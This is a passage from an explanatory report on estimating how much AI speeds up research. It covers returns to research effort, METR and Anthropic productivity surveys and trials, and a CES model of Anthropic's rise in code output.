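Estimates from the history of a single economy vary even more widely. Erdil and colleagues estimated a λ of 1.33 from US productivity data, but those data are too uninformative to rule out either zero or 2. *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas* (Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira, 2024) reports that Klüppel and Knott (2023) estimated −0.1. Almeida and colleagues take the negative value as a sign that researchers get in one another's way. But a negative λ would mean that hiring more researchers reduces the total number of discoveries, so a flaw in the data or the model seems a more likely explanation.

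### Why λ is usually below one

Duplication is the best-known reason. Suppose there are 100 projects and each team independently picks one at random. On average, 50 teams will cover about 40 different projects, 100 teams about 63, and 200 teams about 87. Going from 50 teams to 100 raises the number of projects covered by 60 percent, an elasticity of 0.68. Going from 100 to 200 raises it by only 37 percent, an elasticity of 0.45. So λ can fall as a field gets more crowded, even if every team is equally good. Scientists read each other's papers, which reduces the overlap, but they also tend to choose the same fashionable problems, which increases it.

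Extra money may also go to weaker projects. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), committees score grant applications, and each institute has to fund them in order of rank until its budget runs out. A larger budget therefore funds applications that would have narrowly missed. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, examined funded grants within 25 places of the cutoff and found no significant relationship between a grant's rank and the publications or patents that followed. They note, however, that Li and Agha (2017) looked at all funded grants and found that better-scored ones achieved more. A small budget increase therefore probably funds projects nearly as productive as the existing ones, while a large increase would reach far enough down the ranking to fund less productive ones.

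The same may happen with people. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) model how workers choose between research and other jobs according to their abilities, and fit the model to earnings data. They find that as research expanded, it drew in people with less aptitude for it, and researchers' average ability fell substantially. They attribute a substantial part of the historical decline in research productivity to this fall in ability, which they call transitional because it lasts only while research takes a growing share of the workforce.

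Part of a larger research budget can go to higher wages instead of more research. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee points out that most research spending pays salaries and that the supply of scientists responds little to pay. Using US wage data, Goolsbee finds that federal research spending raises scientists' wages significantly, especially in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Conventional estimates of what such spending achieves may therefore be 30 to 50 percent too high. The higher wages also make research more expensive for firms that receive no federal money, so those firms do less of it.

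Whether λ should include the wage effect depends on whether we want to know what more money achieves or what more research work achieves. Suppose a government raises its research budget by 10 percent, wages rise by 4 percent, and discoveries rise by 3 percent. The elasticity with respect to the budget, which is the number a finance ministry needs, is about 0.3. But the amount of research work has risen by only about 6 percent, so the elasticity with respect to effort is about 0.5. The wage effect may partly explain why Sequeira and Neves find higher estimates in studies that measure effort by labour.

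### Biases that push in opposite directions

Errors in measuring effort usually bias estimates of λ downwards. If the errors are random, some firms that seem to do a lot of research actually do less. They produce fewer patents than their recorded effort would suggest, which makes research look less effective than it is. When a quarter of the variation in recorded effort is noise, a true λ of 0.4 is estimated as 0.3. Comparing each firm only with its own past can make the bias worse, because effort changes slowly within a firm, so errors account for more of the remaining variation.

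Besiroglu and colleagues estimated the computing power used in the final training run of each of 151 image-recognition models, but had no figures for the smaller trial runs before it. They note that the trial runs' share of total computing power varies, so leaving them out adds noise and lowers the estimated elasticity of computing power. If the share were constant, the omission would not affect the estimate.

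Delays usually lower the estimate as well, because a study that stops too early misses some of the results. Azoulay and colleagues found that only 20 percent of the NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 1985 had produced research relevant to a patent within ten years. The delay also varies by field. About 15 years after funding, patents had cited research from more than 60 percent of grants for allergy and infectious diseases, but from only 20 percent of those for mental health. Steady budgets can hide the problem, since a firm that spends heavily this year probably did so last year too. Patents that came from earlier work are then attributed to this year's spending, so the coefficient no longer measures only the immediate effect.

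Measuring progress by patents introduces other errors. US patent grants fell during the 1970s, and *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators*, a survey of their use in economics, attributes the fall to tight budgets at the Patent Office. In a regression covering those years, a shortage of examiners could look like a decline in invention. Patents also differ enormously in value. Of the roughly 232,000 private-sector patents in Azoulay and colleagues' data, fewer than 1 percent relate to an approved drug. λ for patents will be higher than λ for useful progress if extra money mostly produces minor patents, and lower if large laboratories keep more of their discoveries secret.

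Reverse causation pushes the estimate up. Funders prefer fields that look promising, and those fields would have produced more discoveries even without the extra money. Azoulay and colleagues give the example of Gleevec, a leukaemia drug whose success may have attracted public and private funding to research on how cells signal to one another. A regression would treat the resulting discoveries as effects of the funding, even though they came partly from the new opportunity.

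An estimate of λ from single firms may also be wrong for a whole field. A firm that doubles its research may beat its rivals to some patents that they would otherwise have obtained a few months later. The firm's own λ includes those patents, although the field gains very little from them. But the firm's research may also help its rivals, which its own patent count leaves out.

The net effect of these errors is hard to predict. Instrumental variables can correct for both reverse causation and noisy measures of effort, so the higher estimates they produce suggest that estimates from ordinary regressions are too low overall. That inference is only as reliable as the outside causes that each study relied on.

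### Evidence from near-random funding

The NIH cutoff is an unusually convincing outside cause of changes in funding. Azoulay and colleagues divided research into 14,085 combinations of disease, scientific approach and year. For each combination, they took the applications within 25 places of the cutoff and assumed that chance alone would have funded half of them. A research area had a windfall if more than half were funded and a shortfall if fewer were. An area's windfalls were unrelated to those of the year before or after and to the rest of its funding, as one would expect if they were close to random.

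An extra $10 million led to about 2.7 more private-sector patents related to the research area. The average area received $40.6 million and had 24.8 related patents, so the extra money raised funding by about 25 percent and patents by about 11 percent, which gives an elasticity of 0.44. For patents that directly cited NIH-funded work, the elasticity was 0.72. Ordinary regressions with the same controls gave elasticities of 0.59 for related patents and 0.76 for patents that directly cited NIH-funded work.

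This is better evidence that extra research money causes extra inventions than any of the older patent studies. Both elasticities are well above the average of 0.2, but they are imprecise. The 95 percent range runs from about zero to almost 0.9 for related patents, and from about zero to 1.5 for patents that cite NIH work. The gap between the windfall results and the ordinary regressions is well within this uncertainty. The gap may reflect reverse causation, but Azoulay and colleagues offer another explanation. A windfall is unexpected, so it pays for projects that scientists have already proposed, but nobody has time to move into the area.

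The estimate of 0.44 is also not exactly λ. The NIH paid for 28 percent of US medical research in 2008, so 1 percent more NIH money raises total effort by much less than 1 percent, and the elasticity with respect to all research could be higher. On the other hand, a large increase in funding would lead to crowding, weaker projects and higher wages, which a small, unexpected increase mostly avoids. Half of the patents in the study were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for, so counting only patents for the same disease would have missed half the effect.

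Similar evidence exists for equipment, but it does not yield a comparable elasticity. Besiroglu and colleagues cite Helmers and Overman (2017), who studied Diamond Light Source, a British synchrotron that produces intense X-rays for experiments. After it opened, nearby scientists' publication output rose relative to that of scientists elsewhere in Britain. This supports treating equipment as a separate input to research, although some of the local gain may have been work that would otherwise have been done elsewhere in the country.

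### Is doubling researchers' speed the same as doubling their number?

Economists made all of these estimates from human research, to explain growth and guide research policy. None of them measures the effect of AI making the same researchers faster. Erdil and colleagues interpret Sequeira and Neves's low average as a sign that research effort is hard to parallelise, which is a difficulty with adding people rather than speeding them up.

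Several causes of a low λ do not apply when the same people work faster. A laboratory that doubles its researchers' speed does not have to hire less able people or outbid other employers for staff. Duplication does not get worse either, as long as every team speeds up equally. Faster researchers can also use the results of one project to choose the next, whereas twice as many researchers have to choose twice as many projects using what they know today. If a discovery takes ten steps and each depends on the last, doubling everyone's speed halves the time, while adding a second team may not shorten it at all. A λ estimated from headcounts or budgets is therefore probably too low for predicting the effect of faster work.

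That argument holds only if everything else speeds up too. If news of a result still takes six months to reach other teams, a team working at double speed does twice as much in the meantime, including work that someone else has already done, so some of the old duplication returns. Faster teams may also run out of good projects sooner if new opportunities depend on something outside their control, such as better instruments or data from patients. And if experiments take as long as before, researchers may spend much of the time they save waiting for results.

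AI might instead change λ. Almeida and colleagues suggest that AI could help researchers explore many ideas in parallel and rule out dead ends earlier. In one of their models, λ rises in proportion to the logarithm of the level of AI technology, so each doubling of that level adds the same amount to λ. They assume this relationship rather than estimate it, and the assumption is strong because it implies that, with enough AI, λ would rise above one and each new researcher would make the others more productive.

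They also describe ways AI could slow research. A study of bioscientists by Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) found that AI led them to spend more of their time on routine work such as checking and standardising data and supervising laboratory robots. AI can also produce unreliable findings, which other researchers then waste effort building on. A common cause is data leakage, where a system's test data also appear in its training data and make its results look better than they are.

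Large numbers of AI agents are more like extra staff, but they have advantages over human recruits. A company that hires a thousand more researchers has to accept less able candidates, while the thousandth copy of an AI model is as able as the first. One company can also give each copy its own task, so in the example with 100 projects, 100 agents would cover all of them, compared with about 63 for 100 independent teams. Within a single well-run organisation, λ for AI copies could therefore be close to one until good projects run short.

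On the other hand, copies of one model are likely to find the same ideas attractive and overlook the same possibilities. Human researchers differ in training, experience and taste, which spreads them across problems even when nobody coordinates them. In the extreme case, 100 copies that choose for themselves all pick the same project, and adding more achieves nothing. Assigning the copies separate projects prevents this duplication, but it does not help with ideas that none of them would think of. It also does not prevent duplication between companies whose models have learned from similar data. Those models may draw a whole field towards well-explored topics where data are plentiful.

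The choice of λ matters most for AI labour because its quantity can grow so quickly. Ten times the research effort makes discovery 1.6 times as fast if λ is 0.2, and five times as fast if λ is 0.7.

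## Measuring how much AI raises one researcher's output

Any estimate of how much AI speeds up research starts from individual uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies one researcher's output. Estimates for technical workers in 2025 and 2026 range from about 0.8, meaning output fell, to 13. Some of this spread comes from better tools and differences between people. Uplift also depends on how output is defined, and the same person's gain can be small under one definition and very large under another.

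### Three measures for the same worker

METR (2026), in a note on how AI changes people's choice of tasks, defines three measures:

- Uplift on old tasks is how many times faster people could finish the work they did before they had AI.
- Uplift in value is how many times more valuable their work becomes once they have rearranged their time to suit the tools.
- Uplift on new tasks is how many times longer the work they do now would take without AI.

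Suppose a researcher works 39 hours a week. AI lets her write code for experiments ten times as fast but does not help with planning, reading or meetings. It also lets her build dashboards and demos in a few hours, which she never had time for before.

| Hours a week | Old work, by hand | Old work, with AI | New work, with AI | New work, by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, reading, meetings | 29 | 29 | 20 | 20 |
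| Code for experiments | 10 | 1 | 9 | 90 |
| Dashboards and demos | 0 | 0 | 10 | 280 |
| Total | 39 | 30 | 39 | 390 |

With AI, her old work would take 30 hours instead of 39, a gain of 1.3 times. Her new work takes 39 hours but would take 390 without AI, a gain of 10 times. If her team finds the results of one week of her new work as valuable as those of two weeks of her old work, the gain in value is 2 times. Only the gain in value should be used to estimate how much faster research moves. With Redwood Research's exponent of 0.55 for researchers' speed, that gain makes research 1.5 times as fast, while the other two figures would give 1.2 and 3.5.

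METR expects the gain in value to lie between the other two. With AI, the researcher could do 1.3 times her old week's work in the same 39 hours. If she prefers a different mix of tasks, that mix must be worth at least as much, so her gain in value is at least 1.3. Without AI, she could have done a tenth of her new week's work in 39 hours. She preferred her old week, so it must have been worth at least a tenth of the new one, which means her gain in value is at most 10. Economists use the same reasoning to bound changes in the cost of living, by comparing what people bought before and after prices changed.

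The bounds are close together when AI speeds up a task only a little. METR gives the example of an engineer who splits the day equally between writing documents and writing code changes, and who needs both to produce anything of value. The three measures are 1.33, 1.41 and 1.5 if AI doubles the speed of writing code changes, and 1.67, 2.24 and 3 if AI makes it five times as fast.

The argument assumes that 1.3 times as much of everything is worth 1.3 times as much. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) state this formally as the condition that value is homogeneous of degree one. The assumption fails if the tenth experiment of the week teaches less than the first, and the gain in value could then be smaller than the gain on old tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord criticised METR's assumptions about value, and according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #11*, the METR economists replied that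 their main conclusion holds under broader assumptions. A version of that conclusion does hold if one measures the gain in time instead of results. AI then cuts the time needed to match an old week's value by a factor of at least 1.3, and the time needed to match a new week's value by a factor of at most 10, however value depends on the mix of tasks.

The argument also depends on people dividing their time well. But they choose tasks based on the speed-up they expect, and that expectation may be wrong. They may also use AI on a task mainly to learn how to use it. METR warns that such behaviour could even make the gain on new tasks smaller than the gain on old ones.

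METR calls a task that someone takes on only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task". Cunningham and Whitfill give an example from their own experience: one of them started building his own apps once the model Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one from a single request. Writing these apps by hand would have taken months, so his gain on these tasks was huge. But he had built almost none before, which suggests that they weren't worth months of his time.

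Tasks that people wouldn't have done without AI can still be useful. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay on how the company uses its own models, describes more than 800 fixes that Claude made in April 2026, which cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. That estimate overstates the value of the fixes, because Anthropic had never thought them worth four years of anyone's time.

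### What "productivity" can mean for a company

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research lists four things a company might mean by productivity uplift. Two are the serial and parallel labour gains from the thought experiment about a company that loses its AI tools. A third, "current work acceleration", is how much longer the company would have needed to do last week's work without AI. This measures uplift on new tasks for a whole company, and it includes every dashboard built that week. The fourth is the fraction of the work that AI does.

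The fraction of work that AI does is hard to convert into any other measure. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic found Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leading" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. An AI that does 90 percent of the work does not necessarily make people ten times as productive, and Greenblatt considers it much less useful than a tenfold serial gain could be. People still have to understand the work well enough to direct it, and some of it may be work that nobody needed. In the example above, the tasks that AI helped with make up 95 percent of the new week's work, measured by the hours it would take by hand, but value only doubled.

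### Asking people

Most figures for individual uplift come from surveys. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and doctoral students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. It asked about value in three ways:

- how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's
- how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them
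- what fraction of the value of their work they would have produced without AI

The median answers were between 1.4 and 2. A separate question about speed had a median of 3. METR had expected a higher figure for speed and was surprised that the gap was not larger. Someone who spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand has a speed gain of 3.9, even if the website was not needed.

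The answers suggest that people do not reason about these questions very precisely. The months and the fraction differed noticeably, though they should agree because one is the reciprocal of the other. The number of copies was not clearly higher than the number of months, though it should be, because a parallel gain achieves less than a serial one.

About 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, so those who did may have unusual views about AI. METR's own staff and contacts responded much more often. METR checked for inconsistent answers and removed 10 of the original 359 respondents. About two-thirds of respondents had at least one inconsistency, most often working hours that added up to an impossible total.

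METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed a gain of at least ten on two or more of the value questions. Two of them had public work, and METR was confident that both had overstated their gain. It suspected that two more had done the same. One person seemed to have AI agents producing an impressive amount, though METR thought this was better described as a gain in speed or quantity than in value. METR had too little information to judge the other two.

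METR's own employees reported the smallest gains from AI of any group. They know the research on how badly people estimate these gains, and METR leans weakly towards thinking this made their answers more accurate. But they may have overcorrected, or AI may help less with their kind of work.

The median respondent would give up 29 percent of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR treats this as weak evidence, partly because employers, not employees, receive most of the value of extra output.

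### Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

Anthropic has polled its employees about several models. The figures compare their output with what they would produce without AI.

| Model | Respondents | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | fewer than 20 | median 2×, mean above 3× |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 | from 1.3× to 8×, mean 2.5× |
| Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026 | 130 | median and geometric mean about 4× |

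The Opus 4.5 figures cover heavy users of the tools. The researcher Hjalmar Wijk, whose comments wunan reposted on the forum LessWrong, suspected the figures were inflated. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports a mean gain of 152 percent, or 2.52 times the output.

METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic used its Opus 4.6 survey to help argue that the model posed very little risk of automating research. METR judged that the survey provided little evidence either way, because it had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse, its framing was poor, and earlier research had shown that people are bad at judging their own productivity gains. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

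An earlier staff questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, asked people how much more they got done in the same time, with answers in bands such as "0-20% more", and asked them to recall the figure for a year earlier. Such questions can be vague, since "more done" could mean more code, more experiments or better results.

The Mythos Preview poll had eight times as many respondents as the one for Opus 4.6, but Redwood Research objected that Anthropic had not published the question or how long people took to answer it. Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that the serial labour gain was about 1.55 times, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone. He thought employees who had considered the matter carefully would put it closer to 1.5 than to 4. If he believed the serial gain was really fourfold, he would cut his estimate of the time until AI could automate coding from about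 four years to 1.3 years.

Anthropic later explained that the poll asked how much more output people produced with Mythos Preview than without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The company said the true gain in March was probably "somewhat lower" than fourfold, because many respondents might not have thought carefully about the definition or their own biases. It cited METR's research on overestimation. It still found the overall claim plausible, and said a significant fraction of its technical staff were doing their core work several times faster.

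If respondents considered only projects they would have worked on anyway, they left out Cadillac tasks, and the fourfold figure is close to a gain on old tasks. The gain in value would then be at least as large. METR suspects that people who answer Anthropic's surveys instead think of the tasks they do now, which would make the figure an upper bound on the gain in value. A poll that asks for a single number cannot show which tasks respondents had in mind.

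Quick answers may also change when someone asks a follow-up question. For its *System Card* (2026) on Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked 18 people whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One thought it already could, and four gave it an even chance after three more months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with respondents, as the previous model's numbers had, but it did not do so this time.

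Records of what people produce avoid some of these problems. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. The rise is therefore not just a result of hiring more productive people, though some of it may come from employees gaining experience. Counts of output also don't measure its value, and Anthropic says that its eightfold rise in merged code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. More output also takes more time to read, and Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

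### Randomised trials

The best-known evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them comes from a METR trial that ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks with AI took 19 percent longer (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). The developers believed AI had cut their time by about a fifth, overestimating the benefit by about 40 percentage points.

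The tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown no longer describes their effect. Self-reports may still be inaccurate, but subtracting 40 points from a claim made in 2026 would not reliably correct it. The developers in the trial misjudged a small effect of tools that were new to many people. The effect may be easier to judge when an agent finishes a week's work in an afternoon.

In August 2025, METR started a new trial with ten of the original developers and 47 others (METR 2026). They worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 software projects. With AI, the original developers took 18 percent less time and the new ones 4 percent less, which means they worked 1.22 and 1.04 times as fast. Both confidence intervals include zero effect. For the original developers, the interval runs from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more.

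METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low. Many developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who joined, 30 to 50 percent said they held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. Another completed none of the tasks for which METR had disallowed AI.

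Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours by hand. AI saves 10 percent of the time on seven of them and 90 percent on the other three, and the developer submits only the first seven to a trial. The trial measures a gain of 1.11, but the gain over all ten tasks is 1.52, because the total time falls from 40 hours to 26.4.

Time was also hard to measure in the trial, because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running and struggled to say how long each task had taken. Developers who had begun to choose tasks that suited AI may also have submitted some that they would not have attempted before. The measured gain therefore falls somewhere between the gain on old tasks and the gain on new ones. METR concluded that the trial's estimate of time saved is too low, but the gain in value may not be higher by as much.

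A different design would solve only some of these problems. If METR assigned tasks itself, developers could not hold any back, but the tasks might not resemble their normal work. If it let some developers use AI on every task and barred the rest from using it, developers could not avoid particular tasks, but even fewer might agree to join. The trial would also need many more developers to detect an effect.

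### Estimating time savings from transcripts

Trials become more expensive as people become less willing to work without AI, so METR (2026) tried to estimate time savings from records of work people had already done with AI. It used 5,305 transcripts from January 2026, in which seven of its technical staff worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. One language model summarised the transcripts, and another estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts. METR measured the actual time by counting the ten-minute periods in which the person typed at least one message. The estimated time was between about 1.5 and 13 times the actual time, depending on the person.

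METR calls this a soft upper bound on each person's true gain, because the method covers only tasks that people chose to do with AI, including some they would not have done without it. METR checked eight code changes by one employee and found that work the employee would not have done without AI accounted for about 47 percent of the estimated time needed to make the changes by hand.

The gain in a researcher's output also depends on how much of the day goes to work that AI doesn't speed up. METR gives the example of a researcher who codes with AI for four hours, at four times the normal speed, and spends four hours in meetings. Without AI, the whole day's work would have taken 20 hours instead of 8, so the gain on new tasks is 2.5 times. If the researcher had also split the day evenly between coding and meetings before AI, that old day's work would now take five hours, a gain of only 1.6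 times on old tasks.

The language model's estimates of how long tasks would take without AI are also rough. METR compared them with 34 human estimates and found that they were typically within a factor of two or three, and more often too long than too short. The estimates are also for a generic engineer, and people who specialise in a task finish it sooner. When several staff estimated their own time savings for a few days, every estimate was lower than the transcript method's.

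The person with the largest savings ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the other six usually ran between one and one and a half. METR's trials had people work on one task at a time, so their results may leave out a real benefit of AI. But the extra tasks people run in parallel may be less important.

The research group Epoch AI has used language models in a similar way and also treats its result as an upper bound on time saved, because without AI, engineers would have built less or built something different instead of writing the same code by hand.

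Tamkin and McCrory (2025) applied this kind of estimate to the whole economy. As METR describes their calculation, people regularly used Claude for about 11 percent, weighted by wages, of the occupational tasks in a standard US list, and Claude cut the time for those tasks by 80 percent, making them five times as fast. Multiplying 0.11 by the natural logarithm of 5 gives a productivity gain of roughly 17 percent. The logarithm accounts for people doing more of a task as it gets quicker.

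METR thinks the result is probably too high because each entry on the list covers many different jobs. Claude may translate a paragraph five times as fast as a person, but a translator also handles legal documents and scientific works, where Claude may save much less time. If people mainly give Claude the jobs it does quickly, the measured speed-up can be very large even when the gain in value is small.

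### Questions to ask about a claimed gain

- Compared with what? Anthropic's fourfold figure compares Mythos Preview with no AI at all. To estimate how much faster research is moving than last year, one has to divide this year's gain by last year's, because last year's pace already included some help from AI. The median respondent to METR's survey reported a gain of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, so output rose about 1.5-fold over the year. The same people expected a gain of 2.5 by March 2027, which would be a further rise of only 1.25-fold.

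- On which tasks? A claim may cover old tasks, new tasks or only those that people do with AI. If it does not specify, METR's experience is that people usually think in terms of speed, so the gain in value is probably smaller.

- Averaged how? If three people report gains of 1.3, 2 and 8, the median is 2, the geometric mean is 2.75 and the ordinary mean is 3.8. If the 2.5 for Opus 4.6 is an ordinary mean, as it appears to be, comparing it with the geometric mean of 4 for Mythos Preview understates the rise between the two models, assuming that the groups of respondents were otherwise alike. None of these averages gives the gain for a whole company, because a gain matters more for people whose work everyone else is waiting for.

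- Stated by whom? METR recommends asking managers or people who study productivity, who may judge gains more accurately than the staff themselves. Redwood Research would prefer to ask employees who understand the definitions, even if they are not typical. Companies also control much of the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders cannot check most of the evidence behind them.

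## Working out research output when only some tasks get faster

AI speeds up some parts of a researcher's job much more than others. How much a large gain on one task speeds up the whole job depends on the task's share of the job and on how well extra work of that kind can substitute for other work that is in short supply.

### If every project needs the same mix of work

Suppose a researcher spends half her time writing code and half on everything else, and every project needs the two in the same proportions. AI then makes coding eight times as fast. A project that used to take 100 hours now takes 50 hours of other work and 6.25 hours of coding, so she completes projects 100/56.25 = 1.78 times as fast. In general, if coding takes up a share s of the time and becomes g times as fast, output rises by a factor of

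1 / ((1 − s) + s/g)

Making coding 80 times as fast instead of eight would raise the gain only from 1.78 to 1.98. Even if coding took no time, the 50 hours of other work would remain, so her output could at most double. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program gets when only part of it is sped up. Anthropic applies the law to its own organisation, where human code review became a new bottleneck as engineers produced more code.

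### If people can change the mix

Fixed proportions are too strict for most research. When code becomes cheap, a researcher can run ten quick variants of an experiment instead of thinking hard about which one to run. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one kind of work can replace another in this way. Economists usually model it with a CES function, short for "constant elasticity of substitution". If the researcher divides her time so as to get the most research done, her output rises by a factor of

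[s × g^(σ−1) + (1 − s)]^(1/(σ−1))

With σ = 0, this is the fixed-proportions formula. As σ approaches 1, it becomes g^s, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case. The table shows the results if she used to spend half her time coding and can now code eight times as fast.

| σ | Time spent coding afterwards | Code output | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 1.8× | 1.78× |
| 0.5 | 26% | 4.2× | 2.18× |
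| 1 | 50% | 8× | 2.83× |
| 2 | 89% | 14.2× | 4.50× |

If σ is below 1, she moves time away from coding, because the other work now limits her research output. However fast coding becomes, her output can't exceed 2 times its original level if σ is 0, or 4 times if σ is 0.5. If σ is 1 or more, there is no limit.

Coding speed and code output therefore rise by the same factor only when σ is 1. If we know only that coding has become eight times as fast, we can't tell whether research output has risen by a factor of 1.8 or 4.5. Code output is more informative because it also reflects how people chose to spend their time.

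### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reported in an essay that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much finished code per day into the company's shared codebase as in 2024. The essay also gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025, but output per engineer was flat until the end of 2024. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the merged code.

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR calculated what this would imply for the serial labour gain (the same people working faster). He assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding, that AI did not help with their other work, and that the new code was as useful per line as the old. If σ is 1, the gain is the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

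Other values of σ give almost the same answer:

| σ | Coding speed needed for 8× the code | Time spent coding afterwards | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114× | 3.5% | 2.56× |
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07× |

If σ is low, researchers spend much less time coding, so they must code extremely fast to produce eight times as much. The extra code is worth little, but researchers gain a lot of time for other work. If σ is high, part of the extra code comes from more hours of coding, so the gain in speed must be smaller, but each extra piece of code is worth more. In both cases, the two effects nearly cancel.

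They cancel only because the number happens to be close to eight. Writing M for the rise in code output, Kwa shows that for σ near 1, the logarithm of the gain changes by approximately

s(1 − s) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

The term in square brackets is zero when M = e², or about 7.4. If code output rose 30-fold, the same model would give a gain of 3.5 with σ at 0.5 and 8.5 with σ at 2. Anthropic's code output has been growing quickly, so the choice of σ may come to matter more.

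The share of time that researchers spent coding before AI affects the gain much more than σ does. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he says he is quite uncertain about it. With σ at 1, raising the share from 30 to 70 percent raises the gain from 1.9 to 4.3. The gain exceeds 2 only if researchers spent more than a third of their time coding.

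Kwa also uses the eightfold figure to rule out low values of σ. With fixed proportions, code output could at most have doubled. With σ below 0.5, coding would have to be more than 23 times as fast as before, and staff would spend less than 17 percent of their time on it, which he finds implausible. This inference assumes that people divide their time in the way that best advances research. Someone confident that σ is low could use the same figures to argue that Anthropic's staff write more code than is useful.

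### Correcting for less valuable code

AI probably speeds up low-stakes coding more than high-stakes coding. Kwa assumes that the high-stakes speed-up is only the cube root of the low-stakes one. If researchers had split their coding time equally between the two, low-stakes code would now be 22.6 times as fast to write and high-stakes code 2.8 times, and the overall gain would be 2.49. For the splits he considers plausible, the overall gain is between 2.33 and 2.66.

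AI may also use more lines of code to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa's rough central estimate is 1.83, which reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold. Together with the adjustment for low-stakes code, this lowers the gain to between 1.84 and 2.08.

He doubts that wordiness explains more than a factor of about two. Code output per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the following quarter. AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, and by informal accounts the later models are not much wordier, so most of the later growth must have another cause.

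Some of the new code may be barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another, and redoing a project's entire statistical analysis for a single check. Kwa calls such work "Cadillac tasks", a term from Tom Cunningham. The CES formula already allows for some of them, because with a low σ each further piece of code adds less than the one before. A larger correction is needed if people write code because it is fun or because their employer encourages it. Kwa thinks barely useful code could explain the figures on its own only if AI made such code more than 20 times as fast to write and the code was worth only 5 to 20 percent as much as ordinary code.

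Kwa's central estimate for the gain from coding agents is about 2.5, and he thinks it is probably above 2. If AI also made everything except coding 1.3 times as fast, the simple estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, agreed that a gain of 2 was plausible but thought Kwa had concluded too much from a single measure. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Rush estimates that Anthropic is producing only about 2.5 times as much real code. The square-root formula would then give a gain of about 1.6. He also worries that the average per contributor could change if different kinds of staff started or stopped writing code. Kwa thinks a large effect of this kind is unlikely.

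Anthropic could settle much of this with data it already has. It could compare the length of AI-written and human-written code that does the same thing, and publish how the share of working hours its researchers spend on each task has changed. If they still spend about half their time coding, σ is probably close to 1.

### Better at the same tasks, or able to do more of them

Kwa's question concerns one kind of work at one company, while Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) analyses bottlenecks in research generally. (He is not the Charles Jones whose growth models appear in earlier sections.) In his model, people do some research tasks and machines, including microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI, do others. A laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines to get the most progress. The effect of AI depends on the share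 of tasks that machines do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how strong the bottlenecks between tasks are.

When machines become more productive at the tasks they already do, the gain follows the same CES formula, with the machines' share of research spending replacing the share of time spent coding. Labour makes up about two-thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries, so Jones sets the machines' share at one-third. The elasticity of progress with respect to machine productivity equals this share, so making machines 1 percent more productive speeds up research by about 0.33 percent.

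The elasticity falls as improvements get larger. Jones's main examples use strong bottlenecks, equivalent to a σ of 0.5. In that case, research speeds up by a factor of 1.68 when machines become 10 times as productive, 2.04 when they become 100 times as productive, and 2.25 when they become infinitely productive. If AI accounts for only half of the machines' tasks and other machines, such as microscopes, do not improve, even infinitely productive AI speeds up research by a factor of only 1.44.

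The result changes a lot when AI takes over tasks that people now do. The table shows Jones's upper limits, which assume that machines are infinitely productive at every task they do.

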